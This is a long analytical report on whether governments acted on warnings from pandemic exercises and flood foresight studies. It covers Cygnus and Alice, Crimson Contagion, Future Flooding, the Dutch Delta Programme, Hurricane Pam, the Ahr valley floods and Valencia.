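Hallett concludes that Britain would have been far better prepared if governments had carried out the lessons of past exercises. This is doubtful for Cygnus alone. The exercise dealt only with influenza and began in the seventh week of its scenario, so participants could not practise stopping the virus early. A government that had completed all 22 lessons would have had better plans for hospitals, care homes and mortuaries, but it would still have lacked mass testing, contact tracing and quarantine, because no exercise in any of the four nations had tried these out for a pandemic.

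Planning for the wrong disease might have done some harm. The national strategy focused on managing a pandemic and paid little attention to stopping its spread. Jeremy Hunt, the health secretary during Cygnus, later told the Inquiry that Britain should have looked harder at countries that believed they could halt a new virus. Better plans for coping with hundreds of thousands of deaths could have made those deaths seem more acceptable. There is no way to test this, but it is a reason not to judge Britain's readiness by the number of completed lessons.

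Some of the Cygnus lessons would still have mattered with almost any respiratory disease. In the spring of 2020, English hospitals did move patients into care homes, often without testing them. If the government had worked through this problem in 2017, it would have known which homes could isolate new arrivals and which needed more staff, though it would still have lacked tests. Wormald said that Britain never ran out of protective equipment nationally, but that some places ran short and staff had to use the wrong kind. Better distribution and fitting would have helped whatever the virus was.

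Alice and the experience of SARS strengthen the case against the government. In 2005 the Health Protection Agency, a predecessor of Public Health England, reported that countries with large SARS outbreaks had controlled them with contact tracing, quarantine and voluntary isolation at home, even though they had no vaccine, effective treatment or rapid test. In 2017 and 2018 the World Health Organization listed coronavirus diseases among those that most urgently needed research. Yet Hallett found that nobody in the health department or Public Health England considered Alice and Cygnus together and asked how Britain might slow a new disease that could cause a pandemic.

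After MERS, South Korea built up isolation beds and a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. It detected its first Covid cases in January 2020 and began isolating carriers soon afterwards. Taiwan had learned from SARS and did much the same, with early limits on travel. These cases show that governments could prepare such measures before 2020, and that the measures worked in both places in the early months.

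Britain would not necessarily have matched them. Both countries had lived through a frightening outbreak, which probably made officials more willing to spend money and the public more willing to accept quarantine. Britain had one confirmed case of SARS and no deaths. Its main recent experience of a pandemic was in 2009, when the disease turned out to be mild, and Hallett thinks this gave the country a false sense of security. The contrast suggests that governments respond more to a real epidemic than to a simulated one, which is a problem for anyone relying on simulations to get them to prepare.

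Hindsight may have biased these findings, since Hallett and her witnesses knew what had happened. The quarantine finding holds up fairly well, because participants in Alice asked for a plan in 2016 and the department's board discussed the gap the same year. But Alice concerned 650 contacts, and a reader in 2016 would have been much less likely than a reader today to see it as a rehearsal for tracing millions. Carrying out the lessons of both exercises would probably have reduced deaths in the first wave, especially in care homes, though the Inquiry did not estimate by how many.

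### Britain's response since the pandemic

Hallett made ten recommendations in her first report, including a national pandemic exercise at least every three years. After any emergency exercise, she wanted governments to publish the findings within three months and an action plan that names who will do what within six. She also asked them to report to their parliaments every three years on the recommendations they have accepted and their progress in carrying them out. She recommended a permanent independent body, set up by law, to advise governments on preparedness and assess the state of their plans.

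In its January 2025 reply, the British government committed to a national exercise and to publishing the findings, but declined to create the independent body. A reasonable argument for declining is that Hallett had criticised the existing system as too complex, with blurred responsibilities, and a new organisation might have added to the confusion without having the staff or money to fix the problems it found. But nobody outside the responsible departments had checked the readiness board's progress between 2017 and 2020, and the new body could have done so.

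The Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025) links to a public dashboard that tracks the government's progress. The dashboard opened in November 2025, and the office updated it in November 2026. This improves on a private table because journalists and members of parliament can see which tasks are late. But the Cabinet Office also co-chaired the readiness board, so it is partly assessing its own work. By June 2025, less than a year after Hallett's report, the UK Government (2025) had already marked the recommendation on three-yearly reports to parliament as closed. This is odd because the duty recurs, and someone will still have to notice if a later government forgets it.

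Exercise Pegasus, in the autumn of 2025, was the largest pandemic exercise in British history. Every government department took part, along with the devolved governments and representatives of local resilience forums, according to a ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 16th September 2025* (2025). The exercise addressed some of the main complaints about Cygnus. It simulated a new enterovirus from a fictional island, not influenza, and its three main days covered the virus's emergence, attempts to contain it, and efforts to limit the damage, as a minister told UK Parliament. The organisers planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for 2026. In Scotland, Shetland took a fuller part than most areas to test how a pandemic would affect a remote community, the Scottish Government reports.

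The findings have been slower to appear. Live participation ended on 5 November 2025, according to a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Disease Control* (2025), so Hallett's three-month deadline would have passed in early February 2026. The government chose to wait for the recovery phase and publish one report on all four phases. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 15th January 2026* (2026) records a minister telling the Lords that the recovery phase would take place that summer and the report would follow "this winter". In March the health department gave the date as winter 2026. The report does not appear to have come out by early December 2026, thirteen months after the main exercise. Winter isn't over, and a report on the whole exercise may be better than a hurried one on part of it. But the three-month rule exists because lessons lose their urgency, and the government had accepted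 the principle of publishing them.

Officials used early findings from Pegasus without waiting for the report. The findings informed the *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, which the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) published in March 2026 and which covers all pandemics. It replaces the 2011 influenza strategy, which the readiness board was supposed to have reviewed by early 2018. Because the findings are not public, people outside government cannot check whether the new strategy deals with the worst of them.

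The strategy runs to 2030. About £1 billion of investment in health protection supports it, according to HEFMA's *Future pandemic preparedness stepped up in new strategy*, a news item from an association of hospital facilities managers. The plans include better disease surveillance, better access to vaccines and treatments, and the ability to extend testing to the whole population, according to Healthcare Management's *Government publishes £1bn Pandemic Strategy*. The testing plan is a clear change from Public Health England's earlier planning, which was on a scale of hundreds. The £1 billion covers health protection in general, so it is hard to tell how much will go to fixing the weaknesses that Cygnus found, such as those in social care. Britain has now reached the third of the five steps of uptake for some of the lessons from its exercises, and it has until 2030 to show the fourth.

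The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026), published in November, concludes that "the Government appears complacent and the UK is underprepared". The committee considered emergencies of every kind, including war and cyber-attacks at some length, so its conclusion is not specifically about the pandemic strategy. Two of its findings are relevant to pandemics, however. It found dozens of committees, strategies and plans for resilience, most of them unconnected to each other, a finding similar to Hallett's two years earlier. It also learned that Britain's last antibiotics factory closed in 2025, and antibiotics treat the bacterial infections that often follow influenza.

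The UK Covid-19 Inquiry is still publishing lessons. Its seventh report, *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (2026), came out on 19 November and covers the systems that Exercise Alice had pointed to ten years earlier. The government has been responding to the earlier reports one at a time, most recently in October to five recommendations on vaccines and treatments.

### American exercises and Crimson Contagion

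The United States had a similar problem on a larger scale. After Covid arrived, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, reviewed the 74 exercises of 2009–2019, which involved the departments of homeland security, defence, health and agriculture. GAO's *Biodefense* (2021) closely examines 19 after-action reports, eleven from exercises and eight from the real outbreaks of H1N1 influenza, Ebola and Zika. Together they contained more than 500 findings.

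That is an average of over 26 findings per report. With about seven exercises a year, officials could have faced about 180 new findings annually. The true figure is probably lower, because GAO deliberately picked exercises with many participating agencies. Even so, important findings could easily get lost. GAO's main criticism was that the departments did not routinely work together to look for patterns and root causes across exercises. If five exercises reveal the same shortage and a different team writes up each one, the government may record five small problems without noticing that they are part of a larger one.

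GAO also found that the departments had no common process for deciding which abilities most needed practice. It describes the weaknesses as long-standing. GAO says the 19 reports were not a random sample, so nobody can use them to calculate how often American agencies ignored their own findings. A problem can also recur despite attempts to solve it, because it is hard.

The best-known American exercise is Crimson Contagion, which the Department of Health and Human Services ran from January to August 2019 with 12 states and many federal agencies. In the scenario, tourists returning from China brought a new influenza virus to Chicago, and it made 110 million Americans ill and killed 586,000. The department's after-action report describes confusion over which federal agency was in charge, too little money set aside for a response, and a supply chain that could not produce enough masks, needles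 and syringes. The same problems appeared in 2020, and newspapers presented the exercise as an example of an ignored warning.

Crimson Contagion shows that American officials understood the problems shortly before Covid, but it is weak evidence that they neglected the report, because they had little time to act on it. The draft is from October 2019 and the final version from January 2020, when the virus was already spreading. In three months, a government that fully believed the draft could have ordered more masks and perhaps settled who was in charge, but it could not have built factories or passed a new budget.

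Older findings are much better evidence of whether the government acts on warnings than those recorded in October 2019, because officials had years to respond to them. The government distributed tens of millions of respirator masks from the national stockpile during the 2009 influenza pandemic, and had not replaced most of them when Covid arrived a decade later. GAO's collection of after-action reports also goes back to 2009.

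GAO made 16 recommendations in 2021, four to each of the four departments. It asked them to define the abilities the country needs in a biological emergency, set priorities for exercises, report results in a consistent way, and monitor those results together to find root causes. They were to do this through the Biodefense Steering Committee, which brought the departments together under the 2018 national strategy. The departments generally agreed with the recommendations.

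In 2022 a new national strategy put the White House in charge and abolished the committee. GAO reports that no other body took over the committee's responsibilities, and that the departments no longer had the authority to carry out the recommendations. It therefore closed all 16 as "no longer valid", without recording any as implemented. This is unusual, since agencies carry out most of GAO's recommendations within a few years. White House leadership may be an advantage, because the president's staff can give orders to several departments at once, and GAO said it would keep monitoring the new arrangements.

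## Long-range flood foresight in Britain and the Netherlands

British governments did more in response to a study of floods in the 2080s than in response to exercises for a pandemic that could have come at any time. Foresight, the government's programme of long-range scientific studies, published *Future Flooding* in April 2004. Over the next six years the study helped shape a national strategy, new planning rules, a budget increase of about a third and an Act of Parliament, but the government then cut the funding.

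### How Future Flooding worked

Sir David King, the government's chief scientific adviser, commissioned the study after severe floods in 1998 and 2000. He asked how flood risk might change over the next hundred years and how best to respond.

The researchers divided a flood into three parts. The source is the weather that starts it, such as heavy rain or a storm surge. The pathway is the route the water takes, such as a river channel or a street. The receptors are the people, buildings and habitats that the water harms. Each part can change separately. For a village behind a sea wall, higher seas change the source, a neglected wall changes the pathway, and new houses add receptors.

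Experts then judged how much each of 19 influences might multiply the national flood risk by the 2080s. They thought rising seas could multiply the risk of coastal flooding by 4 to 10, while heavier rain could multiply flood risk by 2 to 4 and the growth of towns by up to 3. A computer model used their estimates to calculate the average damage per year under four scenarios, each of which paired a type of society with a level of greenhouse gas emissions.

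| Scenario | Where power lies | Main values | Emissions | Economic growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Markets | International bodies | Consumerist | High | 3.5% |
| National Enterprise | National government | Consumerist | Medium-high | 2% |
| Local Stewardship | Local government | Community | Medium-low | 1.25% |
| Global Sustainability | International bodies | Community | Low | 2.75% |

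If flood policy and spending stayed as they were, risk would be 1.5 to 20 times higher by the 2080s, depending on the scenario. The highest figure comes from the World Markets scenario, where yearly damage from rivers and the sea rises from about £1 billion to £21 billion. But people in that scenario are far richer and have more to lose. At 3.5% growth a year, an economy becomes about 16 times larger in 80 years, so damage would grow only slightly faster than national income. Damage as a share of income is highest under National Enterprise and falls below its 2004 level in the two community-minded scenarios.

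Some officials later complained that the scenarios changed the economy and the climate at the same time, which made the results hard to interpret. In one check, the team ran World Markets with low emissions, and yearly damage fell from £21 billion to about £15 billion, so cutting emissions would help but most of the increase would remain.

The team considered about 120 responses and found that none could reduce the risk by more than 45% alone. A combination of measures, including defences, water storage and planning rules, could bring the worst case down from £20 billion a year to about £2 billion. The engineering would cost between £22 billion and £75 billion by the 2080s. To pay for it, annual spending would have to rise by £10 million to £30 million every year, from £500 million in 2004 to between £700 million and £1.1 billion two decades later. The increases had to start early because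 large defences take long to plan. For example, engineers were already working on an upgrade of London's tidal defences due around 2030.

The warning was well founded by the standards of its time. The researchers used the Environment Agency's risk software, gave a wide range instead of a single forecast, and admitted that their tools for predicting floods from overwhelmed urban drains were inadequate. Hardly anyone contested the findings, but Penning-Rowsell and colleagues point out that almost every flood researcher in Britain had worked on the study, which makes the lack of dissent weaker evidence that the findings were right.

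### From the study to a strategy, a budget and a law

Defra, the environment department, sponsored *Future Flooding*. Before the study was published, Defra was already chairing a committee of several departments that would write a 20-year flood strategy, and it invited the study's lead expert to join. The researchers made no recommendations because Defra had ruled them out. Penning-Rowsell and colleagues think officials would have ignored a more argumentative study.

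The strategy, *Making Space for Water*, appeared in March 2005 and adopted the idea of combining engineering with softer measures such as financial incentives. For *The impact and value of the Foresight research programme*, Dunleavy, Bastow and Tinkler (2008) asked officials how much of the strategy came from the study. One said the study was "30 to 40 per cent significant". This is one person's impression, but it fits the other interviews, in which officials said that many of the ideas had been around for years and that the study had brought them into the mainstream. New planning rules (PPS25) then steered building away from the areas most likely to flood. The communities department said that the study directly influenced both the strategy and PPS25.

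In 2007, the Treasury announced that yearly spending on floods and coastal erosion would rise from £600 million in 2007/08 to £800 million in 2010/11. The Government Office for Science's *Mid-term Review* (2011) says that the Treasury attributed the increase directly to *Future Flooding*. But in the sentence it quotes as proof, the Treasury writes that the study "both highlighted" the growing danger, so the original probably credited a second work as well. Officials told Dunleavy and colleagues that the study was an integral part of the case for more money, but nobody said it had been enough by itself.

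To avoid alarming the Treasury, the researchers presented the rising costs as manageable. One participant told Dunleavy and colleagues that the researchers had also deliberately made some of the results confusing for the same reason. Somebody also tried to get the Treasury to commit to a permanent yearly increase, close to what the study had called for, but it agreed to only three years.

The Flood and Water Management Act 2010 made county and unitary councils responsible for managing local flood risk. It also requires the Environment Agency, which builds and maintains many of England's defences, to keep a national strategy and report on progress. The government took some of the damage estimates in its draft bill from the study. The University of Nottingham's *Informing national and international policy on Integrated Flood Risk Management* presents the Act as the result of the study's findings.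 But the university wrote this to show the impact of its own professor's research, and by 2010 the government also had a major flood to respond to.

### How much the study changed

Penning-Rowsell and colleagues gauged the study's influence by counting citations and writing to 23 people and organisations in the field. Journals had cited the study's reports 81 times, compared with 23 for *Making Space for Water* and between one and five for three other Foresight projects. The 15 replies, some of which combined several people's views, were mostly enthusiastic. The environment department's two respondents called the study high-impact and very influential, while the Met Office, the national weather service, saw "little evidence of significant impact".

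Three of the four authors, Penning-Rowsell, Evans and Hall, had worked on *Future Flooding*, and Evans had led its technical work. To limit bias, the searches and the survey were carried out by two people who had not been involved in the original project: the fourth author, Alistair Borthwick of Oxford University, and an assistant. But Borthwick drew up the list of people to ask in consultation with the government office that runs Foresight, and Hall drafted one of the favourable replies, on behalf of a panel of the Climate Change Committee. The verdicts also include praise from King, who the authors acknowledge was hardly unbiased.

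Even so, they conclude only that the study "did not create policy change but facilitated its legitimation", meaning that it gave authority to a change already under way. Officials had wanted a more strategic approach since at least 1993, and the move from building defences to managing risk had begun before 2004. The findings also suited nearly everyone who had to act on them. Engineers and researchers welcomed a forecast of more floods because, according to the paper, "More flooding meant more budget!" I wouldn't assume that a less convenient warning, presented just as well, would have had the same success.

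### The floods of 2007

In June and July 2007, floods killed 13 people in Britain and damaged about 55,000 homes and businesses. The government asked Sir Michael Pitt, a former council chief executive, to review what had gone wrong. His team commissioned an update of part of *Future Flooding*. The update reached similar conclusions to the original, and Pitt's interim report referred to the study eight times.

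The dates help separate the study's influence from that of the floods. *Making Space for Water* and the first version of the planning rules came before the summer 2007 floods, so the floods cannot explain them. The Treasury published its spending plans that October, and the Act came three years later. Dunleavy and colleagues date the Treasury's decision to 2005, which would rule out the floods as a cause. But they also say it covered "the next three years" from 2008, which fits the 2007 announcement much better. The floods may therefore have helped secure the money, and they very probably helped secure the Act.

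Even the earlier steps were partly a response to real floods. Officials told Dunleavy and colleagues that the floods of 2000 had been a wake-up call, and the study arrived while the government was thinking hard about what to do. The Welsh government told Borthwick, plausibly, that the study prepared the way for the change and that the 2007 floods and Pitt's review sped it up. Without the study, the government might well still have increased spending after 2007, but it would have known less about how much to spend and on what.

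### The cuts after 2010

Defra's *Funding for Flood and Coastal Erosion Risk Management (FCERM) March 2023* (2023) gives the amounts that central government actually spent in England.

| Year | Spending (£ million) | In 2021/22 prices (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2005/06 | 509 | 705 |
| 2007/08 | 500 | 657 |
| 2010/11 | 670 | 825 |
| 2011/12 | 573 | 693 |
| 2013/14 | 606 | 706 |
| 2014/15 | 803 | 925 |
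| 2021/22 | 1,100 | 1,100 |

These figures are lower than the Treasury's £600 million and £800 million, apparently because they cover less. But spending rose by 34% between 2007/08 and 2010/11, close to the 33% the Treasury had promised. The warning had reached the third step of uptake, funding, and the money was being spent.

In 2011/12, the first full budget year after a new government came to power, spending fell by £97 million, reversing more than half of the increase since 2007/08. After inflation, the government was spending slightly less than in 2005/06. Even the lowest spending path in *Future Flooding* would have added about £70 million a year by then, though the comparison is rough because the study's figures also cover other parts of the United Kingdom. In late 2010, one person who replied to Borthwick's letters noted that the government had not followed the study's funding recommendations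 in its recent cuts. He could not say whether the study had made the cuts smaller.

The government also introduced partnership funding in 2011, under which local communities help to pay for their own defences. This let a limited national budget support more schemes, but it did not fill the gap at first. The Environment Agency's income from local levies and other outside sources rose by less than £3 million in 2011/12. The government also gave councils money for their new duties under the 2010 Act, but did not require them to spend it on floods. Since 2021 it has not published how much of their general grant is notionally for floods.

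Spending recovered after more floods. Storms hit southern England in the winter of 2013–14, and the government announced extra money in February and March 2014. Spending rose by almost a third in the following year, then fell again the year after. After floods in the winter of 2019–20, the government provided another £120 million for repairs and, in the same month, promised to double its investment in defences to £5.2 billion over six years. The study had argued for a steady rise because the danger grows steadily, but spending rose in jumps, most of them after homes had flooded.

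### Spending, maintenance and risk by 2026

By 2021/22, spending was about £790 million in 2005/06 prices, back within the study's range for that year of roughly £670 million to £1 billion. After inflation, spending was below its 2010/11 level in four of the next five years, but above it in every year from 2016/17 to 2021/22. A minister was therefore only partly right to tell UK Parliament in March 2026 that the previous government had underinvested in flood defence schemes for more than a decade.

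The more persistent weakness is maintenance. Defra separates capital spending, which pays for new defences and other investments, from resource spending, which pays for routine maintenance, staff and other running costs. Between 2010/11 and 2021/22, the Environment Agency's capital spending grew by about 67% after inflation, while its resource spending fell by about 3%. By 2024 England's flood defences were in their worst condition on record, according to the UK government. Resource spending covers much besides maintenance, so these figures don't prove that neglect caused the decline, but they are consistent with it. New defences also attract more public attention than maintenance does, which gives ministers a reason to favour them.

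The government has since moved £108 million into maintenance. As a result, the share of the most important defences in the required condition rose from 92.1% in mid-2024 to 93.0% in March 2026, according to the floods minister, Hardy (2026). The target for the following year is 93.5%, which would still leave about one in fifteen below the required condition.

New defences have also arrived more slowly than planned. In 2023 the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, reported that the Environment Agency had lowered its forecast for the number of properties better protected by the 2021–27 programme from 336,000 to 200,000. The total had reached nearly 116,000 by March 2025, according to the agency's *Flood and coastal erosion risk management report* (2025), and Hardy's figures imply about 150,000 by March 2026. The government exceeded its more recent target of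 52,000 properties in two years by almost 10,000.

In April 2026, the UK government began a ten-year flood defence programme with £7.9 billion of capital funding, a year before the old programme was due to end. It will spend £4.2 billion of capital and resource money in the first three years. That averages £1.4 billion a year, 5% more than in the previous two years, Hardy (2025) told a member of parliament in *Flood Control*. Inflation of 2% a year would cancel the increase. A ten-year commitment is unusually long for British flood defence, but the money is not fully protected. The government says that investment in longer projects may change at future spending reviews, and it has not yet set most of the resource funding that maintenance depends on.

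It is hard to tell whether the danger has grown since 2004. The Environment Agency estimates that 6.3 million homes and businesses in England are in areas at risk of flooding. The number at risk from surface water, which is rain that collects before it reaches a river or drain, rose from 3.2 million to 4.6 million in a single year, but the agency attributes almost all of that rise to better data and modelling. It expects climate change to raise the surface water figure to 6.1 million around the middle of the century, and the number at risk from rivers and the sea from 2.4 million to 3.1 million. *Future Flooding* had counted only 80,000 properties at risk from overwhelmed drains in the whole United Kingdom, using a different definition. It had also called urban flooding possibly the greatest challenge and the area of greatest uncertainty, and the agency's large revision supports the judgement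 about uncertainty.

Outsiders will also struggle to track progress. Hardy's targets now count "properties benefiting" instead of properties "better protected", and the new category includes places where maintenance stops the risk from rising. This is fairer to maintenance, but nobody can compare the new figures with earlier results. Defra has not updated its official spending series, *Funding for flood and coastal erosion risk management in England* (2013), since October 2023, and its table of actual spending stops at 2021/22. Hardy has promised new statistics later in 2026.

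### The Dutch Delta Programme

The Netherlands has kept up its flood defence for much longer. On the night of 31 January 1953, a North Sea storm broke through the dykes in the south-west and killed 1,836 people. Parliament passed the Delta Act in 1958, and engineers spent the next four decades building dams and storm barriers, the last of which opened in 1997.

The present Dutch system began with a foresight exercise. In 2007 the government asked a committee under Cees Veerman, a former agriculture minister, how to protect the country from rising seas up to 2100 and beyond. No recent flood at home had prompted the request. The committee's report, *Working together with water* (2008), called for stronger defences, a fund to pay for them and someone to direct the work. Much of this became law in a new Delta Act, which took effect in 2012.

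The Act requires the government to keep a Delta Programme, which lists planned measures against floods and water shortages. The law establishes a Delta Commissioner, who proposes an updated programme each year, and the minister presents it to parliament with the budget. A separate Delta Fund, initially worth roughly €1 billion a year, pays for the national share. Its budget is planned more than a decade ahead, and unspent money stays in the fund. Elected regional water boards, which levy their own taxes, pay half the cost of the main programme to strengthen dykes. The law also sets safety standards for each stretch of dyke and requires regular inspections.

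Unlike Britain, the Netherlands has a named commissioner whose job is to keep the programme going after ministers leave. *Future Flooding* depended heavily on King and one supportive minister. The Dutch parliament also created a fund, whereas the British Treasury refused a permanent increase. Parliament can still reduce the fund in an annual budget, and Veerman's committee had wanted stronger protection, with income from natural gas. But a government that wants to cut the fund has to do so openly and explain what it will drop from a published list.

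### Protected money or the memory of 1953?

The fund is too recent to explain most of the Dutch record, since governments had already paid for dams and barriers for half a century without it. The Dutch also set up the fund during a period of budget cuts, so they must have been unusually committed to flood defence beforehand. The fund is therefore partly a result of the persistence it is supposed to explain.

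The memory of 1953 better explains why the Dutch started, but this explanation also has gaps. The same storm killed about 300 people in England. Britain responded by building the Thames Barrier, which began operating in 1982, but made no lasting national commitment. In the Netherlands, the 1953 flood had come from the sea, and its memory did little to speed up work on the river dykes. Local opposition delayed strengthening them for decades, because it meant demolishing houses and spoiling old landscapes. Then the rivers rose dangerously in 1993 and again in 1995, when the authorities evacuated about 250,000 people. Parliament passed an emergency law, and much of the delayed work was finished within a few years.

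Geography matters at least as much as memory. About a quarter of the Netherlands lies below sea level, and much of its economy is there, so a failure of the main dykes could threaten the whole country. British floods are damaging but local, so a British minister who cuts flood spending puts some towns at risk rather than the whole country.

I think the memory of the 1953 flood and the country's geography make Dutch voters and politicians willing to pay for flood defences, and institutions keep them paying between floods. Water boards and legal standards may matter more here than the fund. The boards have taxed landowners for dykes since the Middle Ages, and the standards make a weak dyke a breach of the law that somebody has to fix. When inspectors reported in 2011 that about a third of the main defences fell short, the finding fed directly into the repair programme. It also shows that Dutch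 defences can decay, despite the country's reputation.

This comparison covers only two countries, which differ in many ways, so it cannot establish how much the Delta Fund adds. Anyone who clearly remembers the 1953 flood is now close to 80, and the fund has not yet been through a long budget crisis. If Dutch flood spending survives one without another flood, that will be much better evidence for protecting the money than anything so far.

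## Foreseen flood disasters in New Orleans, the Ahr valley and Valencia

Long-range foresight, such as the *Future Flooding* study, helps a government decide what to plan and build, including dykes that can take decades to complete. A short-range forecast concerns one particular storm, and officials have only hours or days to turn it into an order. Officials in New Orleans, the Ahr valley in Germany and Valencia in Spain had some of both before disasters that together killed more than 1,700 people.

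### Hurricane Pam

Much of New Orleans lies below sea level behind levees, embankments that keep water out but also trap any that gets in. In September 1998 Hurricane Georges headed for the city and turned away at the last moment. Louisiana officials met the following year to work out what would have happened if it had hit, and in August 2000 they asked the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to fund a plan.

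*Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of a US Senate committee's 2006 report on Hurricane Katrina, describes nearly five years of delay. FEMA did not respond at first. In 2001 it paid a contractor $97,000 to gather information, but budget problems, disagreements over scope and the transfer of staff to homeland security then slowed the work. Money for a full exercise came only in March 2004, and the planners had to spend it by the end of September.

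Planners usually write a plan and then test it in an exercise. With six weeks to prepare, the Louisiana team instead designed an exercise that would produce a plan. FEMA thought their proposal too expensive, so they cut six of its 14 topics, including evacuation before the storm. FEMA witnesses said other studies had already covered evacuation. Senator Susan Collins, who chaired the committee, blamed the cuts. She said the original idea had been to simulate an evacuation from a storm that broke the levees, according to Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006).

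More than 300 people took part in a disaster planning exercise for New Orleans in July 2004. In the scenario, a slow-moving hurricane called Pam flooded the city, killed 67,000 people and left 200,000 to 300,000 in need of evacuation afterwards. Hospital generators failed before anyone could move the patients. Two weeks after the exercise, the organisers had a 120-page draft plan.

FEMA then postponed a follow-up session in September because it could not find $15,000 for travel. That was about 1% of the $1.5 million it eventually committed to the project, and the Senate committee thought Louisiana should have considered paying the travel costs itself. Hurricanes were not a priority at the time. Only two of more than 200 American homeland security exercises listed for 2004 dealt with them, according to PBS (2006).

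The next workshop, in late July 2005, focused on buses because about 100,000 people in the area had no transport of their own. Participants wanted 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in position 50 hours before landfall. At 50 seats each, the buses could have carried 30,000 people per trip. But New Orleans lacked qualified drivers, and participants judged transport planning less than 10% complete. FEMA received a draft transport plan on 27 August. Katrina made landfall early on 29 August, so the 50-hour deadline had fallen before dawn on the 27th.

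### What Pam changed in Katrina

Pam correctly predicted the kinds of problems Katrina would cause. Katrina flooded about 80% of the city, cut off hospitals and stranded tens of thousands of people. It killed roughly 1,400 to 1,800 people across all the affected states, far fewer than Pam had predicted, probably in part because most residents left in time. Louisiana had improved its evacuation routes after long traffic jams during Hurricane Ivan in 2004. An earlier FEMA planning document had estimated that 5,000 people could die in the city, which would also have justified hiring buses.

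State and local officials argued that ideas from Pam had reduced the harm. Beriwal, who headed the firm that ran the workshops, made the same case to the Senate in *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (2006). They were partly right. Rescuers followed the draft plan by taking people from the water to the nearest dry ground, and doctors set up the medical staging areas it described. But many of those rescued then waited for days without food or water because no level of government had arranged buses to take them further, even though everyone at the workshops had known that buses would be needed.

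Congress had approved stronger hurricane defences in 1965, after Hurricane Betsy, but they were still unfinished 40 years later. When Katrina struck in 2005, several floodwalls broke under less water than engineers had designed them to hold. By the evening of 26 August, the National Hurricane Center had correctly forecast that Katrina would strike near New Orleans, but the mayor did not order everyone to leave until the morning of 28 August, less than a day before landfall.

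### The floods missing from the Ahr statistics

The Ahr, a small tributary of the Rhine, flooded on the night of 14 July 2021, killing 136 people according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Ministerium reicht Disziplinarklage gegen Ex-Landrat ein* (2026), one more than earlier official figures. At Altenahr, a village in the middle of the valley, the water is normally 0.75 metres deep. It rose to about 10 metres, according to the state environment office's report, *Hochwasser im Juli 2021* (Berkler, Bettmann and colleagues, 2022). The previous record was 3.71 metres, in 2016, which the office classed statistically as a once-in-a-century flood.

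But the gauge's record began in 1946, so it missed the disastrous Ahr floods of 1804, which killed 63 people, and 1910, which killed more than 50. Researchers published estimates of the size of these and other old floods in 2014 and 2015, but the office added them to its provisional statistics only after the disaster. It was probably following ordinary practice, since hydrologists prefer measured data to estimates inferred from marks on walls and the shape of a riverbed that has since changed.

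But a short record can also be misleading. The chance that 75 years of measurements contain no 500-year flood is 0.998⁷⁵, or 86%, and the chance that they contain no 100-year flood is 47%. In 2021 the water spread well beyond the area that the hazard maps showed for an extreme flood. With the old floods included, the office provisionally estimates that a flood like that of 2021 happens at Altenahr about once in 450 to 850 years. Better statistics would have given planners a reason to prepare for something much worse than the 2016 flood, although the 2021 disaster would still have looked unlikely.

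### Forecasts and orders on 14 July 2021

The times below come from Berkler and colleagues and from *Ergebnis der Ermittlungen der Staatsanwaltschaft Koblenz* (Ministerium der Justiz Rheinland-Pfalz, 2024), the state justice minister's account of the criminal investigation.

| Time | Forecasts and state warnings | Action by the district |
|---|---|---|
| 11:17 | Red warning: flood above the 20-year level | |
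| 14:34 | | App warning to avoid cellars and riverbanks |
| 15:26 | Forecast peak at Altenahr above 5 m | |
| 17:17 | Purple warning, the highest level | |
| 17:40 | | Emergency command team begins work |
| 18:26 | Forecast peak lowered to 4.06 m | |
| 19:35 | | App warning to avoid ground-floor flats |
| 20:43 | Forecast peak raised to 6.92 m | |
| 23:09 | | Advice to leave buildings within 50 m of the river |
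| About 02:00 | Actual peak of about 10 m | |

The environment office argues that nobody could have predicted a 10-metre wave. Debris blocked bridges, which held back water and then collapsed, and the office estimates that this added two to three metres. Rainfall forecasts also kept changing. If the office had followed the European flood system that newspapers highlighted, there would have been no red warning on the morning of 14 July. On 13 July that system gave a 74% chance of a flood above the 20-year level, but it flagged almost the whole state, including two rivers that then had no serious flood. The next day it cut the probability for the Ahr to about 32%.

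This is a good defence of the forecasters, but it doesn't explain the district's response. By mid-afternoon the forecast peak was well over a metre above the record, and even the lowered forecast at 18:26 exceeded the record. After the 2016 flood, the district had arranged to receive an automatic e-mail whenever the forecast passed a level it had chosen, but apparently it hadn't tied any specific action to the e-mail.

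The district also had little capacity to act. The emergency team had no duty roster, so it consisted of whoever turned up, and mobile reception in its rooms was poor. The team never had an accurate overview of the whole valley. Jürgen Pföhler, the elected head of the district, was legally responsible for the operation but attended only from about 19:00 to 20:00. A volunteer fire and disaster inspector ran the team. It declared the highest alarm level at about 22:04 but took more than an hour to warn the public, partly because staff had to reach Pföhler and others by phone or e-mail.

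The Koblenz prosecutors closed their case against Pföhler and the inspector in April 2024. They found the district's command system deficient and concluded that Pföhler had in effect evaded a responsibility he could not fully delegate. They also thought a clear call to evacuate had been urgently needed from 21:00. But a conviction would have required near-certainty that a proper response would have saved particular people. Many residents had ignored firefighters' warnings or gone back for their belongings, and others were asleep. The prosecutors' expert thought that by the time the danger was clear, a mass evacuation was no longer feasible and might have caused more deaths. The prosecutors thought Pföhler's presence would probably not have changed the decisions either, because he lacked the expertise to overrule his team.

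A government deciding how to prepare for the next flood doesn't need that much certainty. The same expert said a sound command system would have improved the chances of saving people, though nobody could calculate by how much. At a care home in Sinzig, near the mouth of the river, 12 residents died when the wave arrived at about 02:00. The prosecutors thought another half hour might have been enough to save them. The building stood in the mapped 100-year flood zone, according to the Bundestag's *Kurzprotokoll 48 Sitzung*, so officials could know it was at risk without considering the floods of 1804 or 1910.

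The state has since filed a disciplinary suit against Pföhler with the administrative court in Trier, and he could lose his pension. The court had not set a hearing date by 3 December 2026, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Gericht* (2026).

### Valencia in October 2024

Spain's weather agency issued a red warning, its highest level, for heavy rain in parts of Valencia province shortly after 07:30 on 29 October 2024. The regional government sent its warning to mobile phones at 20:11, more than 12 hours later. By then water had been pouring through towns south of the city of Valencia for well over an hour, and many of the roughly 230 victims were already dead or trapped. The message told people to avoid travelling but did not tell them to stay out of garages and ground floors, where many died.

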